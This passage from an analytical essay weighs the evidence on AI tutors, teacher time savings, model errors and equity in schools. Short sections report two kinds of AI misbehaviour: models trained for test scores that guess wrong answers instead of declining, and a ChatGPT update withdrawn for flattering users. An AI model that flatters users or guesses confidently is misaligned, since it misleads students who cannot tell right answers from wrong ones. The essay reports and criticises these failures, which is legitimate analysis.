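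Students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, but the researchers concluded that copying its answers harmed learning more than its errors did. This counts against Bailey's argument that better models will solve the problem, since a more accurate chatbot would give students more correct answers to copy.

The researchers had given these students the chatbot, so using it wasn't cheating. But many of them used it as a student cheating on homework would, and their exam scores suffered. The trial therefore tests both the tutor that Bailey hoped for and the first risk on his list. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025 under a narrower title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

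Bailey reported the gains, the loss and the safeguards in 2024. In his Senate testimony a year later, he said that GPT-4 tutoring "improved math performance by up to 127 percent" and added that retention required safeguards. He left out the 17 percent loss. He also didn't say that the 127 percent gain was measured on work students did with the tutor open, or that the same students gained nothing on the exam.

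In *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, Bailey (2026) included the loss that had been left out and argued that the tutor's design determines the outcome. His main new evidence was a trial by Chung and colleagues with 770 Taiwanese high school students learning to program. An algorithm chose the next practice problem for half of them, while the rest followed a fixed order. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI, which supports his point about design. But both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial didn't test whether having one helped.

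### Bigger trials, smaller gains

The best result of 2026 came from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used the Guided Learning mode of Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their math lessons. Students in the Gemini lessons worked in pairs toward goals their teacher had set, and also had class discussions. They gained 0.258 standard deviations more than students with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google helped run the trial of its own product, so an independent repeat would be welcome. The trial also tested teachers using AI in class, which is quite different from giving every child a personal AI tutor.

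American results have been weaker. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report an experiment that ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly assigned low-performing students to use Khan Academy with its chatbot, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial math sessions. The chatbot was set to coach rather than give answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a year, which would move a student at the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Students got the practice website and the chatbot together, and Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the chatbot may have added nothing.

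In a companion trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) had 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 practice math on a computer, some with an AI tutor and some without. Students with the tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but they worked more slowly and answered fewer questions. On a test a week later, they did no better overall than students without it. The one hopeful sign was a marginal gain on one practiced exercise when students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

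The worst result came from the University of Maryland, whose provost wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In the fall of 2025, Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes, while the rest taught the same courses without it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compares sections of the same course and finds that final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Thirty professors is a small sample, and grades depend partly on who gives them. Even so, a drop that large is hard to reconcile with the Harvard result, which came from students of about the same age.

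*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), found 20 papers with strong causal evidence, none of them on students in American K–12 schools (kindergarten through high school). By November, a second review from the hub, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, had found 52 papers with evidence that strong in a collection of 1,686. Only five tested students' use of AI in American schools. One of the five had 58 students. Two others evaluated the same reading program, Coursemojo, without random assignment, and found higher scores on state tests. The second review stops at June 2026, so it leaves out the Khanmigo and Maryland trials.

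Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce their work, but that neither use helps consistently. They found no evidence on whether gains last over the long term.

They also cite a trial that complicates the usual advice to withhold answers. Cao and colleagues tested 199 American college students and found that those who got the correct answer and an explanation immediately did better afterward than those who had to work through hints first. This lends some support to Bailey's StudyBuddy prompt, which explains the answer after one try. The results may differ from those in Turkey because Cao's students had to attempt the task first, whereas the Turkish students could ask for the answer before trying.

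### The 5 percent problem

Trials can also have disappointing results because students don't use the tutor, which was Warner's point in citing Holt's "5 percent problem". Makers of math software often report good results among students who used it as recommended. Isegoria's blog post *Education technology is widely used, but growth in achievement has not followed* (2026), which quotes Holt's argument, lists gains of 0.26 standard deviations for Khan Academy, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.22 for i-Ready. But Barshay reports a rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use such programs as directed. Those students may be keener on math, in which case some of the gain would have happened anyway.

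Khanmigo seems to have the same problem. Nearly all the Tennessee students with access tried it at least once, but "engagement was thin", Oreopoulos and Low wrote in a passage quoted by LA School Report. Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors* reported that students mostly ignored the chatbot, asked it about other things or tried to talk it into giving them the answer. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way." Sal Khan had told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students.

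In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a different estimate from the Tennessee trial, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That may be the right figure for a parent whose child will do the work, but a district buying the program for everyone should expect something closer to 0.07.

Bailey's own usage figures have a similar weakness because they leave out students who had access to Khanmigo but never opened it. He told the Senate that Khanmigo had more than 5 million interactions in a month and that 70 to 80 percent of its student users on a given day relied on it for tutoring.

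A little evidence supports Bailey's hope that a talking tutor would hold students' attention. In Arizona, 6,000 middle schoolers had access to Goblins, a math tutor that can talk to them through a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. The half who did at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. Barshay warns that the students weren't randomly assigned, so motivation could explain the difference. Only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more usual target for such programs. Stanford researchers studied another AI tutoring program in two districts, where students were supposed to use it for an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other.

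The Sierra Leone trial largely avoided this problem because the teacher made the chatbot part of the lesson. Oreopoulos and Low suspect that human attention may be "the key ingredient" in personalized learning. If they're right, AI tutors will do the least for children who have no adult to keep them working, the group Bailey most wanted to have them.

### Cheating and overreliance

Students who ignore a tutor may still use a chatbot to avoid work. Few will admit it, so Rismanchian and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a math program that students use from fifth grade through college. Students could paste word problems into ChatGPT more easily than they could enter problems that depended on a graph. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when nobody was supervising them.

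On supervised questions that checked what students had retained, the odds of answering easily pasted questions correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to graph questions. A student who would otherwise have had an 80 percent chance of getting an easily pasted question right would have a 75 percent chance. This wasn't an experiment, and the researchers couldn't see anyone copying. But the pattern is what one would expect if students had skipped the practice, and it matches what happened in Turkey.

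The damage can last for weeks. In a trial by Barcaui, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the other group, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Yet Contractor and Reyes found that American undergraduates who learned an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more a week later than those who used ordinary sources. The gains lasted better among students who had asked AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays, although students chose how to use it.

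Bailey's essay had played down cheating by comparing AI to the calculator. By 2025 he was telling the Senate that AI makes cheating "easier, faster, and more sophisticated", and he wanted schools to respond with oral defenses and work done in class. That should make it harder to get a good grade without learning anything. It won't necessarily make students practice. The Turkish students took a closed-book exam that counted toward their grade in every session, and many still asked for the answer. (Their practice work counted too, which may be part of the reason.)

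In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *A new direction for students in an AI world*, which concludes that the risks of generative AI in children's education now outweigh the benefits. The report argues that the risks differ in kind from the benefits, because AI can improve a lesson, but overreliance on it can weaken the thinking and relationships a child needs to benefit from any lesson. The researchers drew on interviews and focus groups in 50 countries and a review of existing studies. This evidence suits their aim of anticipating what could go wrong, but it can't show how many children AI has harmed or by how much, so the conclusion that the risks are greater is a judgment.

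Burns, who co-wrote the report, was much more hopeful about tutors in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (2026), written the same month. She wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" well-designed ones, relying on four favorable trials, including the Harvard one and Tutor CoPilot. She noted that people worked alongside the AI in three of them. Her position is compatible with the report's, because the chatbot a child has at home is usually not a well-designed tutor. But she was writing before the results from Tennessee and Maryland, and Khanmigo was supposed to be a well-designed tutor.

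School districts had to decide without better evidence. Chalkbeat reported that shortly before classes began in September 2026, New York City officials were still considering whether and how to use AI teaching tools. Later that month, Education Week reported that New York had announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026).

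The evidence gives these districts good reason to be cautious, particularly with younger children, whom researchers have studied least. But a district can stop a teacher from running the kind of lesson that worked in Sierra Leone much more easily than it can stop a student from pasting homework into a chatbot, because it has far more control over what happens in class than at home.

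## Teachers' time, accuracy and unequal access

A chatbot that halves the time a teacher spends writing a worksheet is useful even if no student uses the chatbot, so Bailey's case for AI as a teacher's assistant doesn't depend on how well AI tutors. This case is also easier to test than claims about tutoring, because researchers can measure how long teachers spend on such tasks over a few weeks.

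### How much time teachers save

The best-known figure is 5.9 hours a week, which adds up to about six weeks over a school year. It comes from Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of 2,232 public school teachers for the Walton Family Foundation, one of the organizations Bailey advises. The figure covers only the 32 percent of teachers who used AI at least weekly. Another 28 percent used it less often, and 40 percent didn't use it at all. Averaged over all teachers, the saving was 1.7 hours a week in schools without an AI policy and 2.3 hours in schools with one. (Gallup calls the second figure 26 percent greater. It is 35 percent greater; 26 percent is the difference as a share of the larger number.)

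Teachers who use a tool every week have mostly found that it works for them. The 5.9-hour average leaves out teachers who tried ChatGPT, had to fix what it wrote and gave up. A principal therefore can't use that average to predict what would happen if the rest of the staff started using AI weekly.

The estimate of time saved is uncertain even for regular users. Gallup asked them how many hours AI saved or added each week on each of six tasks, such as grading and making worksheets, and summed the answers. To answer, a teacher has to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. If she overestimates the savings by half an hour on each task, the total is three hours too high.

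Randomized trials avoid the first problem. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research in schools, has paid for two. In one, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers in 68 schools for ten weeks. Teachers at some schools prepared lessons with ChatGPT and a short guide to using it, while teachers at the others used no generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, about 25 minutes (31 percent) less than the other group's 81.5. Experts who didn't know which group had produced which materials saw no sign that the ChatGPT group's were of lower quality.

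The second trial tested Aila, a lesson planner from Oak National Academy, the public body that publishes free lesson materials for England's schools. It ran for ten weeks in the fall of 2025 with 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, 49 minutes less than the comparison group's 3.3 hours. Quality was again no worse with Aila. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the saving compared with using no AI may be larger.

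Oak had expected a much larger saving. When it launched Aila, about 60 teachers had reported saving around three and a half hours a week, according to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*. That is more than four times the saving in the trial, and slightly more than the comparison group's entire planning time. The teachers were different, and some may have had more to plan, but the gap illustrates why enthusiasts' estimates need checking.

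Teachers in the trial used Aila for only about 7 percent of their lessons in an average week. For a primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two, so Aila would have to save nearly half an hour on each of those lessons to reach the reported 49 minutes a week. The comparison group averaged only about eight minutes of preparation per lesson. The saving is possible if teachers used Aila only for the rare lessons they had to plan from scratch. But the times came from diaries kept by teachers who knew which group they were in, and some may have recorded what they expected to find. The foundation gives the result a high security rating, and teachers who used Aila more saved more time, but I still consider the 49 minutes less certain than the rating suggests.

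Use also fell during both trials. Becky Francis, the foundation's chief executive, said in *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* that AI was far from a "silver bullet" for workload. Neither trial covered grading or office work, so a keen user might well save more than an hour a week overall. But the controlled evidence supports a saving of 25 to 50 minutes on planning, far less than six hours.

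### Whether the time goes to students

In the spring 2023 poll that Bailey cited, 13 percent of teachers said they had used ChatGPT at school, and another 9 percent had used it both there and in their free time. Gallup found that 60 percent had used some AI tool for work in 2024–25, and *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) puts the latest figure for K–12 educators at 59 percent. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reports that use held steady over the past year. However, GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, that found 85 percent for 2024–25, well above Gallup's 60 percent.

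The plateau raises doubts about Bailey's argument that better models will bring better results. Models improved greatly over that year, but the share of teachers using them barely changed. The Aila trial suggests one reason is that teachers seldom plan a whole lesson from scratch, because they already have last year's lesson and want to change part of it.

Bailey hoped that teachers would spend the time they saved with students. Brenan reports that 64 percent of the educators who use AI say it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them, which works out at about 38 percent of all educators. Some teachers told Gallup that they now gave students more meaningful feedback. Another liked finishing work during contracted hours and "not having to stay late". Leaving on time is a real benefit in a job that averages 50 hours a week, but it is different from the extra time with students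 that Bailey hoped for.

*AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports similar results from a YouGov poll of 1,033 British teachers for BETT, an education-technology trade show. Half said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours. One in ten said it had added to their workload. Teachers whose workload fell but whose hours didn't may have spent the saved time on students, or on more paperwork, as Lutz Fernandez feared. Neither English trial measured how teachers used the time they saved.

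In Gallup's 2025 survey, 37 percent of teachers used AI at least monthly to prepare lessons, but only 16 percent used it that often to grade. If Warner is right that grading shows a teacher what students have understood, more teachers have so far used AI for the safer of the two tasks.

### Better models that still guess

Bailey predicted that the models' abilities would soon "far exceed their current capacity", and they have. When he wrote, GPT-3.5 still had trouble with some basic mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, under one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Bailey also expected prices to fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates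 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

His suggestion that errors would dwindle has held up less well. Models now get far more questions right, but many still give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens, as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In the fall of 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). It was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026).

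GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it can't answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, a model with a rate of 59 percent gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer about 12 times. A model with a rate of 4 percent gives about one wrong answer.

A student who gets "I don't know" from an AI will turn to a teacher or a book, but a wrong answer looks to her just like a right one, because she doesn't know the subject well enough to tell them apart. Riley could defend his algebra when Khanmigo questioned it because he already knew how to do it. The danger is smaller with fractions, where current models rarely make mistakes, than with a history project on an obscure local event.

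Kalai and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why more capable models still guess. Most tests of AI give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing, just as a multiple-choice exam does when it has no penalty for wrong answers. The low rates for Google's models suggest that developers can reduce guessing if they try. A school choosing a chatbot should probably ask about guessing before exam scores.

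Teachers are supposed to catch what the models get wrong. However, NFER, the research foundation that ran the ChatGPT trial, reports that only about half of the teachers found it easy to review the tool's output. Teachers who were less confident in their science were more likely to save time, but they are presumably also less likely to notice mistakes in a draft. The expert panel's verdict on quality is reassuring, but the panel judged the materials as a whole and did not separately assess those from the least confident teachers.

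### Whether monitoring improves the system

Bailey claims that checking a chatbot's output reduces its errors by giving the system real-time feedback. This is true for some of the people who check it. A company that runs an AI tutor can collect its mistakes, rewrite its instructions or supply worked solutions, as the Harvard and Turkish researchers did before their trials. Teachers' corrections may never lead to such changes. OpenAI has said that, by default, it doesn't train its models on conversations in its education versions of ChatGPT, a protection that schools have good reason to want.

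When feedback does reach the developer, it can make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this behavior. Students' ratings would carry the same risk if they favored tutors that give away the answer.

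### Three figures in the essay

Several of the numbers Bailey used to show rapid progress need correcting. He took GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam from OpenAI. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the February exam in Illinois, many of whom had failed in July. GPT-4 still passed comfortably, but Martínez estimated that among first-time candidates it ranked at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays.

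Bailey writes that the score of Google's medical model rose from 33 percent in December 2020 to 85 percent in March 2021. The dates can't be right, because Google hadn't yet announced PaLM, the language model it was built on. Google's Med-PaLM scored about 67 percent in December 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 85 percent in March 2023. The 33 percent matches the score that *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal et al., 2022) lists for GPT-Neo, a much smaller model from outside Google. So Google's model gained about 18 points in three months, not 52, though that is still impressive.

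Bailey also wrote that GPT-3 had nearly 100 times more training data than GPT-2. He seems to have confused data with parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which rose from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. GPT-2's training text came to 40 gigabytes, and the filtered web pages that made up most of GPT-3's data came to 570 gigabytes, a large increase but much less than a hundredfold.

These errors weaken the argument only slightly, because the models were improving quickly and went on to do far more than pass a bar exam. But the essay advises readers to check AI's work as they would an intern's, and its own errors make the pace of improvement look even faster than it was.

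### Who gets the benefit

Bailey's two-sentence paragraph on equity concerns access to computers and the internet. Those gaps still matter, but falling prices have made the model itself one of the cheaper parts of providing access. Schools also need people who know how to use it, and the cost of their time has not fallen 13-fold as the model's price has.

Richer districts seem to have taken up AI first. The California School Boards Association's *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI* describes a RAND survey in which 25 percent of English, math and science teachers used AI in 2023–24, and use varied with their students' socioeconomic status. *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (Diliberti, Lake and Weiner, 2025) found that 67 percent of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI by the fall of 2024, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty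 ones. Gallup found a smaller gap in use between types of area, with AI used by 65 percent of suburban teachers, 58 percent of urban teachers and 57 percent of those in towns and rural areas.

Most teachers are working out for themselves how to use AI. Malek Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report that only 18 percent had any formal guidance from administrators in early 2026. Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) reports that 69 percent had no guidance of any kind on using AI for tutoring or one-on-one instruction. How a school uses AI therefore depends a lot on whether it happens to have a teacher who enjoys experimenting.

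The trials differ on who gained most. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained most, which would widen the gap within a class. With Tutor CoPilot, children whose tutors had low ratings gained most. In the Aila trial, newer and less confident teachers did, though teachers who were confident with technology also did well. Perhaps AI helps weaker teachers catch up with better ones, while students need some knowledge already to use it well. If so, a poor district with many new teachers might do better to give AI to its staff than to its students. But these are comparisons of subgroups within a few trials, so they are much less reliable than the main results.

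There is even less evidence on the gap between rich and poor schools. The Tennessee trial enrolled only low-performing students, so it can't show whether they would have caught up with classmates who had the same software. Walker and colleagues found only five strong studies of American schoolchildren using AI. England's Education Endowment Foundation has opened a £2.5 million fund to address what it calls an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects learning, as Kenney (2026) reported in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*. Bailey's fear that AI will widen the achievement gap and his hope that it will bring expertise to children who lack it remain largely untested.
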